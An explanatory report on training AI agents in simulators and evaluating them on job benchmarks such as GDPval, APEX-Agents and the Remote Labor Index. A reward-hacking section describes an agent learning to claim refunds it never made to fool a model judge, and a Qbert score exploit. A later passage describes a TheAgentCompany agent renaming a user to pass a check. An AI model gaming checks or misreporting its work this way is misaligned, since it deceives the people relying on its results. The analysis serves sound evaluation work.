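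The average is higher than that of several much larger models, although those models had no comparable training. To test whether adjusting the difficulty mattered, the researchers also trained an agent on new tasks from a task writer that did not aim at 50%. GenEnv did 12.3% better than this agent. It also scored slightly higher on validation tasks (0.458 against 0.438) than an agent trained on about 3.3 times as much additional data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

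These final tests didn't involve real users or live services either. Guo and colleagues also split the ALFWorld tasks into single steps and scored each turn of the BFCL conversations separately, so the largest gains don't show that the agent can complete a long task. On TravelPlanner, which requires a complete plan, the agent gained only 2.3 points.

The task writer's reward also has the weakness that it depends only on the batch's success rate. A batch in which half the tasks are trivial and half have wrong answer keys would earn the maximum reward but teach the agent nothing useful. A developer using this method should read a sample of the generated tasks and check that the agent actually failed the ones marked as failures.

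### How training exploits a simulator's errors

An agent under test may run into a simulator flaw by accident, with little effect on its score. But a training algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores best, so it will tend to teach the agent to exploit any flaw that raises its score. Scoring well without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model judges whether an agent's simulated refund was successful. When the agent attempts the refund, it succeeds 40% of the time. When it merely claims to have made the refund, the judge marks the refund as successful 60% of the time. At first, the agent makes false claims in only 1% of cases, so the judge records a success rate of 40.2% when the true rate is 39.6%, a difference small enough to overlook.

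Suppose that each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its reward. The ratio of false claims to genuine attempts grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in every round. After 12 rounds the agent makes false claims in 57% of cases, and after 20 rounds in 97%. By then its measured success rate has risen to 59%, while its true success rate has fallen to about 1%.

GRPO can strengthen a rare trick even faster. If only one of 16 attempts earns a reward, the formula gives that attempt a value of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. These values are the same whether the successful attempt solved the task or fooled the judge.

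In a 2018 study, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained agents on Atari games with an algorithm that makes random changes to an agent and builds on the versions that score best. In Qbert, a game about hopping between platforms, one agent finished the first level and then began jumping around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. The trick worked in only eight of 30 test runs, but those eight were enough to bring the average score to about 250,000. A developer who saw only that average might conclude that the agent had mastered the game.

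Language models that act as simulators often lose track of what an action has changed, which gives agents many openings of this kind. The best protection is to base the reward on something the agent can't change through words alone, such as the final state of a database. The SIMA Team made a similar but smaller correction to its tests. Some tests had counted a task as complete when certain words appeared on the screen, so an agent could pass by briefly opening the right menu. The revised tests require the words to stay on the screen for several seconds.

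### Telling transfer from overfitting

An agent has overfitted when it has learned details of its training environment that don't hold elsewhere. SIMA 2's results in ASKA are good evidence that training in varied worlds can produce skills that transfer to a new one. Simia provides narrower evidence, because its agents moved to a different simulator but did the same kind of work there.

Other results suggest that training may transfer poorly. Guo and colleagues also tested ReSearch and SearchR1, two 7-billion-parameter agents that other groups had trained for search and planning. ReSearch averaged 34.7% on the five benchmarks and SearchR1 averaged 33.5%, hardly better than the general model's 33.0%. On BFCL, both agents scored 5.0%, 2 points below the general model.

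To find out what an agent has learned, a developer has to keep some material out of its training. What she keeps back determines which kind of overfitting she can detect:

| Kept out of training | Example for the refund agent | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Complaints about products it has not seen | It memorised particular cases |
| Tools | A payment system with different names and fields | It learned one set of commands |
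| Whole environments | Another shop, with its own records and policy | It learned the habits of one shop |
| Simulator and scorer | A different model as the customer, and a database check in place of a judge | It exploited one simulator or judge |

A low score in a new environment doesn't prove overfitting, because the new environment may simply be harder. The developer should therefore test the agent in both places before and after training and calculate

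T = (gain in the new environment)/(gain in the training environment)

Suppose training raises the agent's success rate from 40% to 90% in the shop where it practised and from 35% to 55% in another shop. T, the gain in the other shop divided by the gain in the practice shop, is 20/50, or 0.4, so less than half the improvement carried over. A value near 1 would suggest a general skill, and a negative value would mean training had made the agent worse elsewhere.

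One unfamiliar shop isn't enough, even with a thousand tasks, because all the tasks share that shop's peculiarities. Ten unfamiliar shops with a hundred tasks each would give a more reliable estimate. The developer should also leave a few of these shops unused until the end. If she repeatedly uses the same shops to pick the best version of the agent, she is in effect training on them.

Testing the agent on simulated shops held back from training can't reveal a mistake that all the simulated shops share, such as having customers who always give their order number. The developer therefore also needs to test it on real cases that weren't used to build the simulator or train the agent.

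## Setting and scoring simulated job tests

A shop can test its refund agent on its own past cases. But an evaluator who wants to know whether agents can do legal research, bookkeeping or video editing needs samples of many kinds of work and a way to tell good work from bad. Four job tests differ in how they choose these samples and score the work.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with working office tools, simulated coworkers and 175 tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, selected from finished work bought from freelancers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote around 33 staged projects. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues work for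 Mercor, which sells AI developers data produced by professionals.

The later scores below come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

| Test | Best agent in the original paper | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | – |
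| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026) |

The 2025 scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models tested. The columns also mix different measures. GDPval's percentage is the share of comparisons in which graders judged the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, it is the share of projects that a client would accept, and in the other two, it is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement.

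### Choosing the work

OpenAI's team chose occupations by their weight in the economy, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its work as digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The test covers many occupations but has only 30 tasks for each, and the published grades cover just five per occupation, or 220 in total.

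Xu and colleagues also began with employment and wage figures, but they dropped jobs that need physical labour, such as nursing, and simulated a single software firm. Students, engineers and project managers wrote the tasks, partly from their own ideas of what office staff do. Agents completed more of the programming tasks than the administrative and financial ones, although many people would find programming harder. A firm that wants an agent for its accounts would therefore learn little from the overall score of 30%. The researchers also didn't test people on the tasks, so nobody knows what a competent employee would score.

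Mazeika and colleagues bought work samples from freelancers, most of them on the marketplace Upwork, instead of inventing tasks. They excluded physical work, projects that need contact with the client, and anything graders couldn't inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects therefore skew towards work that a grader can look at or listen to, such as 3D models, videos and music.

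For APEX-Agents, teams of professionals acted out each project for five to ten days, sending emails and producing reports while one of them played the customer. They then wrote tasks that used the resulting files, and could try drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and make the tasks harder. This may have distorted the ranking. Those three models all scored about 18%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the writers hadn't used, scored 23% and 24%. GPT-5.2 may be better than GPT-5, but that explanation is less likely for Flash, which is Google's cheaper alternative to Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who makes a test harder by trying it on one agent can't use it to compare that agent fairly with others.

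### What the agent knows and whom it can ask

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent little beyond the information it needs. An APEX-Agents project contains 166 files on average, including duplicates and unfinished work on other matters, so the agent has to find the relevant ones. This can affect the score. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's team shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. If the refund shop's test supplies the order number, delivery date and relevant policy clause, it tests only the last step of the job.

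In TheAgentCompany, the agent can message coworkers played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, a coworker, Alex, told the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent decided it was finished and did not contact her. The original versions of the other three tests have a single prompt and a single delivery, so their scoring doesn't reward an agent that would have asked a sensible question or penalize one that guesses right. A shop whose customers leave out details should include test cases where the correct first step is to ask.

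### One GDPval task from brief to verdict

In one GDPval task, the agent is an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, and a prospective client wants a quote. Brand and Burnham summarise the brief. The agent receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and must return an Excel file. The task reaches a verdict as follows:

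1. A professional in the occupation writes the request, attaches the price list and prepares a quote of their own.
2. A language model checks the task for omissions, and at least three people review it. One of them, from the same occupation, confirms that a colleague could complete it with the information given.
3. The model under test prepares the quote three times.
4. Three other professionals compare each version with the human quote. The files carry no names, and a comparison takes over an hour on average.
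5. Each grader records a win for the model, a loss or a tie, which gives nine verdicts.

Suppose the graders prefer the model's quote three times, prefer the human's four times, and call two ties. The model's win-or-tie rate on this task is then 5/9, or 56%.

The graders may still guess which quote came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and that OpenAI's models often used long dashes. Graders also reward different qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. A buyer who cares mainly about correct prices should look at the graders' reasons as well as the total.

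### What a "win or tie" rate means

A rate of 74% means graders found the model's work at least as good as one professional's in 74% of comparisons. It doesn't mean 74% of the work was correct, because a quote with one wrong price can beat a quote with two. It also doesn't mean the model could do 74% of an account manager's job, which includes talking to clients and working out what they need.

A score of 50% doesn't mark equality with professionals either. Two equally good professionals would each win half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. If a share t of comparisons are ties, each professional's win-or-tie rate is

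(1 − t)/2 + t = 50% + t/2

GPT-5.2 Pro tied 14% of the time, so it would score 57% if it won and lost equally often. Adding ties to wins can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, while another setting of GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties, so a 10-point difference in wins became a 3-point difference in total score.

Work that loses to a human expert's version may still be usable. OpenAI had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic category, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, made up 3% of the sample. In 23% of cases, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human version.

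To estimate what a rate w is worth in time, Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R the review time and H the time the professional needs alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, but with w at 39%, T is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. With GPT-4o, w was 12.5% and T is about 464 minutes, so the professional would finish sooner without it. At these averages, w has to exceed about 28% for the model to save any time. The formula leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

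### How far to trust the graders

Experts often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. OpenAI's team scored a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71% between experts, and 66% between experts and an automatic grader based on GPT-5. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would average 50%, so the automatic grader was about three-quarters as far above chance as the experts were. It agreed with experts less when it graded strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. The team recommends it as a cheap approximation, not a replacement for experts.

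The Remote Labor Index has three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues had found that work could satisfy a detailed checklist and still look unprofessional. Their graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the grading is reliable, because they rejected almost everything. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents improve.

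The Center for AI Safety tried to replace these graders with a model judge. It adjusted the judge on older agents until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%, then used it on two newer agents. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two versions of an agent, but not to estimate how often clients would accept the work.

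The judge had trouble operating the design software it needed to inspect the work properly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, but a grader could see this only by opening the model.

APEX-Agents simplifies grading by splitting each task into about four true-or-false requirements, all of which an agent must meet to pass. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly rejected 1.9% of the requirements that agents had met and wrongly accepted 1.3% of those they had missed. If errors are independent, the judge would fail about 7% of correct answers on tasks with four requirements (1 − 0.981⁴). This estimate rests on only four wrongful rejections, and the judge made no mistakes on the experts' own 480 answers. Gemini 3 Flash also led the ranking it was judging, though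 a small check found no sign that it favoured its own answers.

### Checks that reject correct work or pass empty work

A program that checks the result can make systematic mistakes too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and an agent is credited with solving one if its changes pass the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

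High scores on such a set can also be misleading. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. It failed only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 with faulty tests. A faulty test may reject some correct solutions and accept others, so an agent can pass by choosing the same details as the original programmer. An agent can also pass from memory, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

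The opposite fault is to pass an agent that has done nothing. Suppose 30 of the refund shop's 100 test cases are invalid claims, and the checker only compares the final database with the correct one. An agent that never acts leaves the database unchanged and scores 30%. The checker should also look for a message that refuses the claim and gives the right reason.

An agent may also satisfy a check without doing the work. One agent in TheAgentCompany couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it changed another user's name to that person's. If the check had only required a message to someone with that name, the agent would have passed.

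Before testing any agent, the shop can find many of these faults by giving its checker some prepared attempts:

| Attempt | Correct verdict | Fault if the checker disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The refund as staff made it | Pass | The answer key or the program is wrong |
| A valid refund made in a different order of steps | Pass | The check demands one method |
| No action on a valid claim | Fail | The check passes empty work |
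| A message claiming a refund that never happened | Fail | The check believes what the agent writes |

People can also check the tasks by doing them. When experts who hadn't written the APEX-Agents tasks attempted 96 of them, Mercor found minor problems in 10%.

### Partial credit

If an agent completes nine of ten steps, its developer may want to know that, even though the customer still has no refund. Xu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints worth points and calculated

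score = 0.5 × (points earned/points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of tasks but had an average score of 39.3%. The extra 9 points came from the 69.7% of tasks that it failed, which means that it earned about 26% of the available points on those tasks.

The gap between the pass rate and the partial score can be much larger. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work with 122 public tasks, the leading agent passes 45.9% of tasks and has a partial score of 77.4%. Partial credit can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 passes one more task than GPT-6 Astra but has a lower partial score. The pass rate matters more for a shop that will let the agent act alone. Partial credit is more useful for finding where the agent stops.

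### Comparing an old score with a new one

A rising score can reflect a better model, a better setup or a changed test. In the Remote Labor Index, the first agents had one hour and $30 for each project. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, $150, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the organisers had extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably explain much of the later rise. The value of the completed work also matters. Manus completed 2.5% of projects in 2025, but these made up only 1.2% of the set's total value because it mostly completed cheap ones.

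The two APEX-Agents scores are even harder to compare. The original result came from 480 tasks with eight attempts each, while Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 240 tasks and three attempts. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that the tools changed during the year and that the public leaderboard runs models at their highest reasoning setting. Mercor also released version 1.1 in September, and the 82.4% may come from either version. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Datta and Vidgen, 2026) warns that even a different revision of the program that runs the agent can make scores incomparable.

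Newer models may also have trained on the tasks, because Mercor published all 480 with their answers in January. An evaluator can gauge the possible effect by comparing scores on public tasks with scores on new ones that developers haven't seen. Mercor did this for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the public tasks and 47.5% on Mercor's extension, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.4% and 45.8%. However, the new tasks may be harder, and Mercor has an interest in the result because it sells private test data.

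### Success once and success every time

τ-bench uses pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. Evaluators often also report pass@k, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, pass^k is pᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Evaluators average each figure over all tasks.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% of APEX-Agents tasks on a single attempt, 36.7% at least once in eight attempts, and 13.4% all eight times. Succeeding at least once is useful when a person can easily review several drafts and pick the best, but the agent has to succeed every time if every attempt goes straight to a customer.

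Models with similar average scores can differ in consistency. On version 1.1, Mercor (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, more than any other model, but some models with similar single-attempt scores completed more tasks at least once. Mercor says one of the main reasons attempts differ is the agent's tendency to look for clarifying information. A model might search the messages and find a missing figure in one run, but not look for it in the next.

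An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of eight successes in a row if the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 20%. It still averages 90%, but it will complete about 80% of the tasks eight times in a row. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest, the figure is 90%. The APEX-Agents results follow the same pattern. With a 24% chance on every task, Gemini 3 Flash would have completed about one task in 90,000 all eight times.

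Attempts can also fail together for a reason outside the task. If the shop runs all eight while the courier's system is down, that one fault may cause all eight failures. If it runs them all while the system is working, eight successes are little evidence of how the agent handles an outage. A test also restores the records after each attempt, while in the real shop a wrong address saved during one refund is still there for the next. The shop should spread its repeats over different days and include some runs in which the agent handles several refunds without a reset.

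## Judging whether a job-test score predicts performance at work

An employer who needs someone to handle refunds can give applicants sample cases, score their answers and, a year later, compare the scores with how well the new staff do the job. If the high scorers usually do the job better, the test has predictive validity, meaning its scores forecast a result measured later in real use. Psychologists have checked hiring tests this way for decades. There is much less evidence of this kind for AI agents.

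### What hiring tests predict

A work-sample test, the hiring test most like a simulated job test, asks applicants to do a piece of the job, such as welding a joint or taking a staged call from a customer. Researchers usually measure its validity by correlating scores with supervisors' ratings. The correlation is 1 if ratings rise in exact proportion to scores, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

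Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) estimated a correlation of 0.54 between work sample scores and job performance in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, the highest of any method they listed. Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland (2005) combined a larger set of studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity* and estimated 0.33. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used that lower figure in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and also reduced the estimates for other common methods.

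| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive-ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

These are not raw correlations. Roth and colleagues observed an average of 0.26 for work samples and then allowed for errors in the supervisors' ratings:

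corrected correlation = observed correlation/√k

Here k is the reliability of the ratings, or roughly how well two supervisors agree about the same worker. A k of about 0.62 turns 0.26 into 0.33.

Another correction deals with the applicants who didn't get the job. If an employer hires only high scorers, nobody learns how the low scorers would have done, and the remaining scores may be too close together to predict much. If scores are u times as spread out among all applicants as among those hired, a correlation of r among those hired becomes

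ur/√(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.33 and u = 1.5, this gives 0.46. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overcorrected. Many studies tested current employees who had not been hired on the basis of the test, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would. For cognitive-ability tests, the older corrections had raised the correlation from an observed 0.28 to 0.51. Some specialists consider the revision premature and would keep more of the correction. A follow-up by the same group, *Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems in Light of New Findings*, advises employers to consider how much validity varies as well as its average.

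A test whose scores have a correlation of 0.33 with job performance is useful, but it will often rank two applicants in the wrong order. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the applicant with the higher score is the better worker with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That probability is 61% for a correlation of 0.33 and 68% for 0.54.

### From applicants to agents

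The hiring evidence makes it plausible that how well someone performs a sample of a job's tasks predicts how well they will do the job. But that evidence comes from people, and agents differ from people in ways that affect a test.

An applicant who writes a good refund decision can almost certainly also remember what a colleague told her that morning, so a short test doesn't need to check her memory. An agent may write the decision well and still forget what it was told. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) makes a related point about professional exams, quoting Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Exams favour what language models are good at, so a model that passes may have far less of the other skills the job requires than a person who passes.

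Applicants can practise for a test, but a developer can train a model on thousands of similar tasks, which may raise its score more than it improves its work. A new employee also remains the same person after being hired, whereas if the developer updates the model or the shop rewrites its instructions, the old score comes from a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

A hiring study may include hundreds of workers, but a thousand copies of one model count as only one worker, and models from the same developer are closely related. The spread of ability among the models tested can also make the correlation too high, the opposite of the error in hiring studies. A researcher who includes every model from the past two years may find a high correlation simply because newer models are better at most things, while a shop chooses among current models that are much more alike. If the correlation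 is 0.9 across all the models and scores are only a quarter as spread out among the shop's candidates, the formula above gives a correlation of 0.46 for the candidates.

### The case that scores predict

Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval, their test of professional tasks, as an early indicator of AI's economic effects. Firms took years or decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, so adoption rates and economic growth showed the effects of those technologies late. The researchers argue that testing what models can do gives clearer evidence than these measures, and gives it before most firms have adopted AI.

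Brand and Burnham, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to correlate with real usefulness. They think agents that score high would change jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. They don't expect high scores to mean that agents can replace whole jobs.

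These are reasonable expectations, but neither publication compares scores with later results at work. An early indicator is useful for forecasting only if people know roughly how large an effect follows a given rise in scores, and how soon. GDPval's first results date from 2025, so there has been little time to find out. OpenAI also sells some of the models that GDPval tests.

### Unrepresentative tasks

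One objection is that job tests leave out most kinds of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to categories of work from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Two people checked 90 examples, and agreement was about 90%.

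The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields do most of their work on computers but hardly appear:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and using computers, and largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, but its 47.8% coverage of fields means that it has at least one matching task in each of 11 of the 23 job families.

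A test can predict job performance even if its tasks don't represent the job. Cognitive-ability tests don't include tasks such as welding or processing refunds, yet their scores correlate with performance in many jobs. Programming tests might similarly predict how well agents do legal work, if agents rely on the same abilities for both. Wang and colleagues compare the content of tests and jobs but don't measure how agents perform in those jobs, so their results can't settle whether unrepresentative tests predict agents' job performance.

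The mix of tasks matters when agents have different strengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test is 80% programming and 20% customer contact. Agent A succeeds at 90% of the programming tasks and 50% of the customer contact tasks, while agent B succeeds at 75% and 70%. A scores 82% on the test and B scores 74%. In a job that is 30% programming and 70% customer contact, B would succeed at 71.5% of the tasks and A at 62%. A business can correct for this by weighting the results to match its own work, but only if the test includes enough of each kind of task and separate scores are published.

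### Self-contained tasks

Brand and Burnham's main reservation is that the three tests they reviewed leave out the exchanges in which employees ask what a client wants, show a draft and revise it. The tests also leave out the policies and strategy that a firm's employees have to follow. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or communication with other people.

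Many tasks are also short. Wang and colleagues broke agents' work into its smallest meaningful steps and found that most tasks outside computing, business and office work had six or fewer. Even in software engineering, where agents have the most practice, success rates fell sharply as the number of steps grew. A score that comes mainly from short tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a case that takes a week.

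GDPval also has a problem that may worsen with time. Brand and Burnham found that in about 5% of its tasks, the agent is supposed to work as if it were a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened. A newer model may therefore score higher on such a task without being better at forecasting.

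However, some real work is self-contained. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, describes a test built from fixed-price freelance jobs, each with a single delivery that the client had accepted. The average payment ranged from $35 to $250, depending on the type of work. For a client who buys product descriptions this way, the test task is close to the real one. But people did the original jobs, so the clients' acceptance doesn't show that they would have accepted an agent's work.

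A self-contained test may rank agents correctly even if it overstates how well they would all do at work, unless some are much better than others at asking questions.

### Passing a check and having work accepted

An automatic check may pass work that an employer would send back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this problem in programming in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

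The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, without knowing who had written each patch. The projects had merged all of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% this time. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

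The size of this gap is uncertain. Without the adjustment, it is 35 points. The 68% comes from 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its confidence intervals. METR also counted nearly every patch that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked 27 problems and found only one where this was wrong, but OpenAI's audit found at least 82 problems in the whole benchmark whose tests rejected correct solutions. If maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches, the gap is smaller than METR estimated.

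METR's study gave each agent one attempt and no comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to write acceptable code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that reviewers in real projects merged agents' changes faster than people's on average, but that changes from four of the five agents received more comments. The difference in speed isn't a fair comparison because developers may give agents simpler tasks. The comments show that a change often goes through a discussion that METR's study left out.

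### Finishing tasks and raising output

Even acceptable work may not increase what a firm produces. METR tested this with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

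A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time among the 47 new participants (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left certain tasks out of the trial for the same reason. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The average saving is 35%. If she leaves out half of the tasks on which AI would save 60%, the trial measures a saving of 27%. METR had also cut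 the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to record the time they spent on each task.

Time is also an incomplete measure, because people may spend the time they save on less important work. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value in different questions, but warned that respondents find such quantities hard to estimate.

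*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a shared program, and colleagues normally review them before merging. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2.

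AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two methods that compared adopters only with colleagues who hadn't adopted yet gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These averages include the early months of use, when gains were smaller. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect remains uncertain.

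The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a merged change in 2026 had often received less human scrutiny than one in early 2025, so the company's measure of success no longer meant the same thing.

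*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output as a multiple of the level before adoption |
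|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Many of the new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The release figure covers only the minority of developers who had released software shortly before adopting AI, and the study leaves out most software that companies build for internal use.

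Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. A release needs code, but it also needs people to review, combine and launch that code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code C and human effort H had equal weight at one stage of production (an assumption made here only for illustration), output Y would be

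Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, doubling the amount of code, C, raises Y by 21%. Multiplying C by 2.8 raises Y by 24%, and even unlimited code raises Y by only 26%. A better agent would therefore add very little once people are the bottleneck. A refund shop whose staff approve every payment could have the same problem, since an agent that prepares twice as many decisions doesn't give the staff more time to read them.

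### Levels and predictions

Most of these results don't test whether agents with higher scores produce better results at work. METR's patch study shows that automatic scores overstate how often maintainers would accept an agent's patches, but the scores could still predict which agent maintainers would prefer. The developer trials and the two larger field studies compare people with and without AI. To test prediction, researchers need to compare the scores and work results of several agents.

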